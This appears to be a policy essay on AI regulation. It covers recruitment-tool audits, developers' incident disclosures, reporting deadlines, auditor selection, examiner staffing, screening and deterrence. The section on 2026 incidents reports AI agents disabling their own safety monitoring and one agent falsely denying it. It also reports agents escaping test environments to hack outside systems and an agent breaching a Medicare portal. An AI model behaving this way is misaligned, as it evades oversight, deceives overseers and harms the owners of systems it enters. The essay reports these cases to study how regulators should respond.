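Mondaq's *AI tools in recruitment* reports that some tools guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names, and some let recruiters filter out people with legally protected characteristics. Some also seemed to collect far more personal data than they needed. The ICO (2024) made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part.

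These audits show that cooperation can uncover serious faults, and a supplier that fixes one may improve hiring at many employers. But the ICO examined developers and suppliers, so the findings cannot show how employers used the tools. An employer might switch on a filter that the supplier had advised against, or reject everyone below a score that the supplier meant only as a guide. Inside Privacy's *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools* reports that the audits also left out generative AI and tools that process biometric data. A supplier that accepts a recommendation has only promised to act on it, so the ICO would have to test the tools again to find out whether they had changed.

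The cooperation effect may also make the market look better than it is, and a regulator with the power to compel audits can estimate by how much. Suppose it invites 40 suppliers to be audited, 25 agree, and auditors find unlawful filtering at five of the 25. The regulator then picks ten of the 15 refusers at random, compels them to be audited, and finds unlawful filtering at six. The estimate for all 40 is 5 + (6/10 × 15) = 14, or 35%, compared with 20% among the volunteers.

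### The incidents AI developers disclosed in 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two further cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

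The developer Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The four incidents do not include one that UK government testers reported.

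These disclosures contain details that outsiders could hardly have obtained, but nobody can use them to compare the companies' safety. A developer that has published no incidents may have better-behaved agents, weaker monitoring or stricter rules about what it publishes. Some developers also let outside testers examine their internal monitoring, but this access is voluntary, and a company can withdraw it if the results are embarrassing.

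Disclosure can also come too late to help the people affected. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". During those months, officials could not check what the agent had reached or whether the weakness was still there.

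#### Whether punishment discourages disclosure

On December 4, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The EU's AI Act may not cover the tests. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption applies to them, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

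Other companies could conclude that they should say less. American businesses had similar worries about disclosure in the 1990s, after the brewer Coors paid for an audit and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. Pfaff and colleagues write that Colorado then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's own disclosure, although the state would never otherwise have known about the emissions. Cases like this led several states to protect companies' internal audits from use in court, or to grant immunity to companies that reported and corrected violations.

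A regulator would lose more by punishing a disclosure when fewer others could have exposed the incident. If an agent breaks into another organisation's computers, the victim may notice, so the developer gains less by staying silent. But probably only the developer or a whistleblower can reveal that an agent has weakened the developer's internal monitoring. Heavy fines for such incidents could deprive regulators of information they have no other way to get.

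The Commission should still investigate a break-in that the company responsible has described, because the company may have left out important facts. But it should put the same questions to developers that disclosed less, or the most open companies will receive the most scrutiny. If it finds violations, it should greatly reduce the penalty for a company that reported promptly and completely, but not for one that waited months or left out the worst part.

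### Deadlines that replace goodwill

Some American states now require AI developers to disclose safety incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million.

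The Australian government waited at least two months to hear about the Medicare breach, far longer than the reporting deadlines in either California's or New York's law. But those laws would not necessarily have helped, because a report to state officials does not automatically reach the government whose system an agent has entered. The laws also rely on the developer to recognise that an incident meets the legal definition.

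New York's fine may be too small to make a reluctant developer report an incident. If the developer sees a one-in-ten chance that the state will discover an incident it hides, its expected fine is at most $100,000, or 0.02% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The bad publicity from a report could easily cost more.

These laws also do not cover most deployers. A lender whose chatbot gave 5,000 customers the wrong interest rate would not have to report it under either. Financial and consumer regulators could set their own deadline, such as 15 days after a firm learns that an AI fault may have harmed more than 100 people. The report should give the system's version, the dates and the number of people affected, and the firm should have to preserve the logs. An official could compare a report with a sample of the logs in perhaps two days.

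### Who should pick and pay an AI auditor

From 2028 Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It is the first American state to do so. How much the audits reveal will depend partly on who chooses the auditors and how they earn their money.

| Audit | Who picks the auditor | Who pays |
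|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund |
| Gujarat, since 2015 | Software, at random | The plant, at a fixed price |
| British skilled person review | The FCA or the firm | The firm |
| New York City hiring audit | The employer | The employer |

Unless Illinois assigns the auditors, developers will hire their own. An auditor with only three or four possible clients would then take a serious risk by writing a harsh report. A legal requirement for independence may not be enough, since New York's State Comptroller found potential problems with auditors' independence even among published hiring audits.

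The Gujarat result suggests that developers should pay a fixed fee into a fund, and that the state should draw each auditor at random from a list of qualified firms that have no other business with that developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, as auditors of advanced AI would. A second team should repeat part of the work in a random fifth of the audits, and auditors should earn more when their results match the second team's. They should not be paid for each fault they find, because that would reward long lists of trivial faults.

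Back-checks should work better on AI models than on factory emissions, which can change between visits, because a saved copy of a model stays the same. If an audit costs £208,000, the average for an insurance review, and a second team repeats a quarter of the work in one audit out of five, back-checks would add about £10,400, or 5%, to the average cost of an audit.

Randomly assigning auditors will be harder for the most advanced models. If only three firms can audit one competently and two of them already work for its developer, the state has only one left to assign. Many more people can test a lender's scoring model or an employer's hiring tool, so regulators could start with those deployers and build a larger pool from the auditors who do that work.

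## How many checks a regulator can afford

Suppose a regulator has 12 examiners, each with 200 working days a year after holidays and training. If a full examination takes one examiner 30 days, including preparation and the report, the team can complete 80 a year. With 2,000 deployers, it would examine each one about once every 25 years. Examining each one every five years would take 60 examiners.

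### Screening firms before examining them

The regulator can find more violators by screening every firm quickly and fully examining only the suspicious ones. Software could hold test conversations with each deployer's chatbot and scan a sample of its logs for signs such as three-second reviews. If an official then spends half a day per firm checking the results, the screening takes 1,000 of the team's 2,400 days. The other 1,400 days are enough for 46 examinations.

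Suppose 200 of the 2,000 deployers break a rule, the screening flags 160 of them, and examiners recognise every violator they visit. Without screening, 80 random examinations would find about eight violators. With it, the result depends on how many of the 1,800 compliant firms the screening flags by mistake:

| Compliant firms flagged by mistake | Total firms flagged | Share of flagged firms that are violators | Violators found in 46 examinations |
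|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 178 | 90% | 41 |
| 5% | 250 | 64% | 29 |
| 20% | 520 | 31% | 14 |
| 50% | 1,060 | 15% | 7 |

At a false-alarm rate of 50%, the regulator finds fewer violators than it would by choosing firms at random, because it has spent 1,000 days on screening that provides little information. False alarms are also a bigger problem when violations are rare. If only 20 of the 2,000 firms broke the rule, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean that only about one in seven flagged firms was a violator.

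A short second check can recover much of the loss. At the 20% rate, officials could spend two days on each of 97 flagged firms, reading a few dozen files and asking the firm to explain them. If this check keeps 90% of the violators and clears 80% of the false alarms, about 40 firms go on to a full examination, including 27 violators. That is nearly twice as many violators as before, in the same 1,400 days.

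The screening still misses 40 violators, and misses more if the rule concerns software that customers never see and the firm's logs omit. The regulator should therefore use perhaps ten examinations a year on randomly chosen firms that the screening cleared. In most years these would find no violators. If they found three, the regulator would know that its screening wasn't working.

### What happened when bank examiners left

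Research on banks provides good evidence that how much time examiners spend on firms affects what those firms do. In the 1980s, the agency that supervised American thrifts, which take savings and make mortgage loans, moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the office's 48 supervision employees left rather than move. Two field agents remained to monitor almost 500 thrifts.

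*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that the thrifts responded by making riskier loans, growing faster and relying more on low-quality capital. More of them failed, and the failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent thrifts. In 1986 the agency sent in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks. The additional risk-taking then stopped, according to an earlier version of the study.

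Thrifts in other districts followed the same regulations but did not take the same risks. A slump in the local economy is also an unlikely explanation, because Kandrac and Schlusche found none of these patterns at similar institutions with a different supervisor. The examiners left because of the move, not because of anything the thrifts had done, so the episode is close to an experiment. But the district lost nearly all its examiners at once, so the study can't show what happens when a regulator loses one examiner in ten. Thrift managers also knew they were taking risks, whereas a lender that doesn't know its scoring model discriminates would not behave differently because examiners had left.

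Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied smaller differences in attention. A bank that is among the largest in its supervisory district receives more of the supervisors' time than a similar bank in a district with larger ones. The banks that received more attention held less risky loans, were less volatile and suffered less in industry downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. They could differ from the similar banks they were compared with in ways the researchers did not measure.

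Moving hours from one group of firms to another can also raise overall risk. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) estimated how Federal Reserve supervisors divided their working hours. Large banks took fewer hours for their size than small ones. After the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors shifted time to the largest banks, and the estimates imply that this raised risk on average across all banks. A regulator that sent its 12 examiners only to the biggest deployers could protect many customers per visit, but small lenders would soon notice that they weren't being inspected.

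These studies measured financial risk rather than hidden violations, so they can't show how much AI deployers would change their conduct. A regulator also can't judge from one scandal whether it has enough staff. The New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016), explains that a prudent, well-supervised bank can still fail through bad luck, so a single failure provides almost no evidence of whether supervisors did their job.

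### Staffing and coverage in 2026

The SEC examined 14% to 16% of American investment advisers each year from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2024. Bureaucracy Times' *The SEC Published Its Priorities. The Budget Published the Odds* (2026) takes the later figures from the agency's budget request, published in April 2026:

| Fiscal year, ending in September | Advisers examined | Examination staff, full-time equivalents |
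|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13% | 1,066 |
| 2026 | 9% (projected) | 942 |
| 2027 | 11% (projected) | 952 (requested) |

An adviser could expect an examination about every seven years at a rate of 15% a year, and about every 11 years at 9%. The count includes narrow examinations and visits prompted by tips, so an adviser that nobody complains about may wait much longer. Between 2025 and 2026, staff numbers fell by 12% but projected coverage fell by almost a third. The budget request does not explain the difference, but the loss of experienced people may be one reason. GAO's *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026) reports that about 18% of SEC employees left in fiscal 2025. Of 61 employees GAO interviewed that May and June, 33 said that departing colleagues had unique knowledge or specialist expertise.

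The CFPB, which ran the paired tests at BancorpSouth, has shrunk much further. Its staff fell from 1,748 in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026, according to Legum, Crosby and Sims (2026), in *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on December 1, 2026, found that the agency had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. The CFPB told GAO that it wanted to reduce the burden on firms and respect the legal limits on its authority. It has also proposed cutting its workforce by 67%, but those layoffs are on hold until the Senate confirms a new director, as Berry (2026) reported in July in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*.

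Staff losses can also make it unsafe for a regulator to hold the records it demands. Law360's *CFPB Audit Flags Cybersecurity Gaps Amid Staff Departures* (October 2026) reports that a federal watchdog found the CFPB had not promptly fixed serious security weaknesses or consistently tracked its data. An agency with these problems should not collect a year of chatbot conversations.

The European Commission's AI Office had about 85 staff in December 2024, about 30 of whom worked on implementing the AI Act (Voss, *Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024). By 2026, before its enforcement powers took effect in August, it had more than 140, including over 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Fortune reported on July 31, 2026, that the office was adding another 38 people. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended that the office have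 at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030 (cited in Lawfare).

The AI Office oversees the companies that build general-purpose models, so most of this growth will not help anyone examine a lender or an employer. National market surveillance authorities will check most high-risk systems. They can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A separate authority may do this work for financial institutions. The AI Act requires member states to give these authorities adequate resources but sets no minimum number of staff. The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so governments still have a year to hire people before the checks begin.

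### Finding people who can test a model

A regulator can fill every post and still have nobody who can run a scoring model. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the EU AI Office was advertising jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, while technical staff at top AI companies could earn more than $1 million. The office can hire only EU citizens, and hiring took months, so some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

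Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but does not regulate companies, had about 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. According to Transformer, it can pay more than ordinary civil-service posts do and recruit people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two people had left the AI Office for the institute that year.

Regulators of deployers don't need to compete for people who can build the most advanced models, because a competent data scientist can replay a lender's decisions. If each of the 80 examinations takes five days of a data scientist's time, the team needs two data scientists. A small regulator that does ten examinations a year needs 50 days, so four such regulators could share one data scientist.

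If lenders, landlords and insurers all use the same scoring model, a shared technical unit could also test it once for all their regulators. But each regulator would have to wait its turn, and the unit's staff would know less about lending law than a lending examiner. The examiner should therefore write the question, and the unit should design a test to answer it.

Firms could also lend engineers to the regulator for a year. An engineer from a software supplier would know where such companies keep old versions and which shortcuts they take. But an engineer who expects to return has a reason to go easy on the supplier, and could take the regulator's test scripts back to it. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can also happen without the prospect of a job. The OCC's examiners accepted Wells Fargo's explanations partly because they respected the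 bank.

The regulator should not let borrowed engineers see the list of test accounts or work on cases involving their employer, its customers or its competitors. In a market with three large suppliers, the restriction on cases could exclude an engineer from nearly all of them. Such an engineer would be more useful training examiners.

Contractors are quicker to hire than employees, but they take what they learn with them when they leave, and many sell services to the firms the regulator examines. The SEC has not used contractors to replace the employees it lost. Between the end of fiscal 2024 and May 2025, it went from 5,000 employees to 4,200 and from 2,000 contractors to 1,700, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC enforcement actions drop sharply, with focus shifting to investor fraud*. Contractors suit work with a clear end, such as building the screening software, as long as the regulator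 owns the code and an employee can run it.

### What AI can do for the regulator

A regulator with too few examiners may hope that AI will make up for the shortage. The law firm Morgan Lewis predicts in *SEC Enforcement Trends for Investment Advisers* (2026) that staff cuts will lead the SEC to do more off-site examinations based on data. Such examinations would not let examiners watch employees work.

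There is little measured evidence of how well AI tools choose cases to check. The IRS dropped its old sampling method before evaluating its AI-based one, so it lost the chance to compare them fairly. A regulator that introduces an AI tool should choose some cases with the tool and some by the old method for at least a year, without telling examiners which are which.

The time an AI scoring tool saves is easier to estimate than the number of violations it misses. Scoring the 700 test conversations would take two experts 233 hours. Suppose an AI model scores them first and flags 70 as failures. The experts then check those 70 and a random 70 of the 630 that the model passed, which takes about 47 hours. If they find no failures among the passed conversations they check, the other 560 could still contain around 25. This check is good enough for deciding which firm to examine next, but not for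 publishing a failure rate.

### Whether a few checks can deter many firms

Regulators with small teams often reply that they don't need to visit every firm, because a few well-publicised penalties will make the rest behave. For a firm that weighs costs against benefits, this works if

p × F > g,

where p is the chance that the regulator catches and penalises the firm in a given year, F is the penalty, and g is what the firm gains in that year by breaking the rule.

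Suppose the lender must have an employee review every refusal properly. That would take eight more employees at £37,500 each, so the lender saves £300,000 a year by letting its present staff click "agree". If the regulator makes 80 random examinations among 2,000 firms, a violator's chance of being caught, p, is 4%, and the penalty has to exceed £7.5 million to outweigh the saving. With screening and a false-alarm rate of 5%, p rises to about 15%, and a penalty of just over £2 million is enough. If the law caps the fine at £1 million, the lender's expected loss is £40,000 a year without screening and about £150,000 with it, both less than the £300,000 it saves by breaking the rule.

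The regulator can raise the penalty without a higher cap if it can also make the lender pay back past gains. If the regulator has a 15% chance of catching a violator each year, it takes almost seven years on average, and by then this lender would have saved about £2 million. If the lender had to repay all of that with interest, even a modest fine on top would make compliance cheaper than violation. But the regulator would need logs from the whole period to prove how long the practice had lasted, and the EU's AI Act requires firms to keep them for only six months.

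Publicity can help because managers respond to the chance of a penalty they believe they face, but it doesn't increase the number of examinations. The regulator could divide the 2,000 deployers into 25 groups of 80 and announce which group it will examine in full this year. Those 80 firms would have a strong reason to comply, but the other 1,920 would know they were safe until next year. This approach suits violations that rarely recur once fixed, such as a missing log. It works poorly for hurried reviews, which a lender can resume the week after the examiners leave.

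Publicised penalties also need to be large and frequent enough for firms to notice. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion, both lower than the year before, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The law firm adds that the agency's leaders do not measure success by these totals and want staff to do more. The CFPB used to start about 29 enforcement actions a year. Legum and colleagues report that it started only one between April 2025 and October 2026, against Synapse, a financial technology company. Synapse had failed to account for at least $60 million of customers' deposits, and the CFPB fined it $1. A larger fine might have achieved little because Synapse was already bankrupt, but a $1 fine gives other firms no reason to fear a similar penalty.

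The calculation also assumes that the firm knows it is breaking the rule. A lender that has never compared its model's results for men and women cannot weigh the penalty for discrimination. The regulator can instead require every deployer to test its system once a year and send in the results. At an hour each, officials could check 2,000 sets of results in about 290 working days, roughly an eighth of the team's year. A firm that sent nothing would almost certainly be fined, so if a test costs £20,000, a £25,000 fine would make skipping it unprofitable. Some firms would invent their results, as some of Gujarat's auditors probably did, so officials would have to repeat a random sample of the tests.
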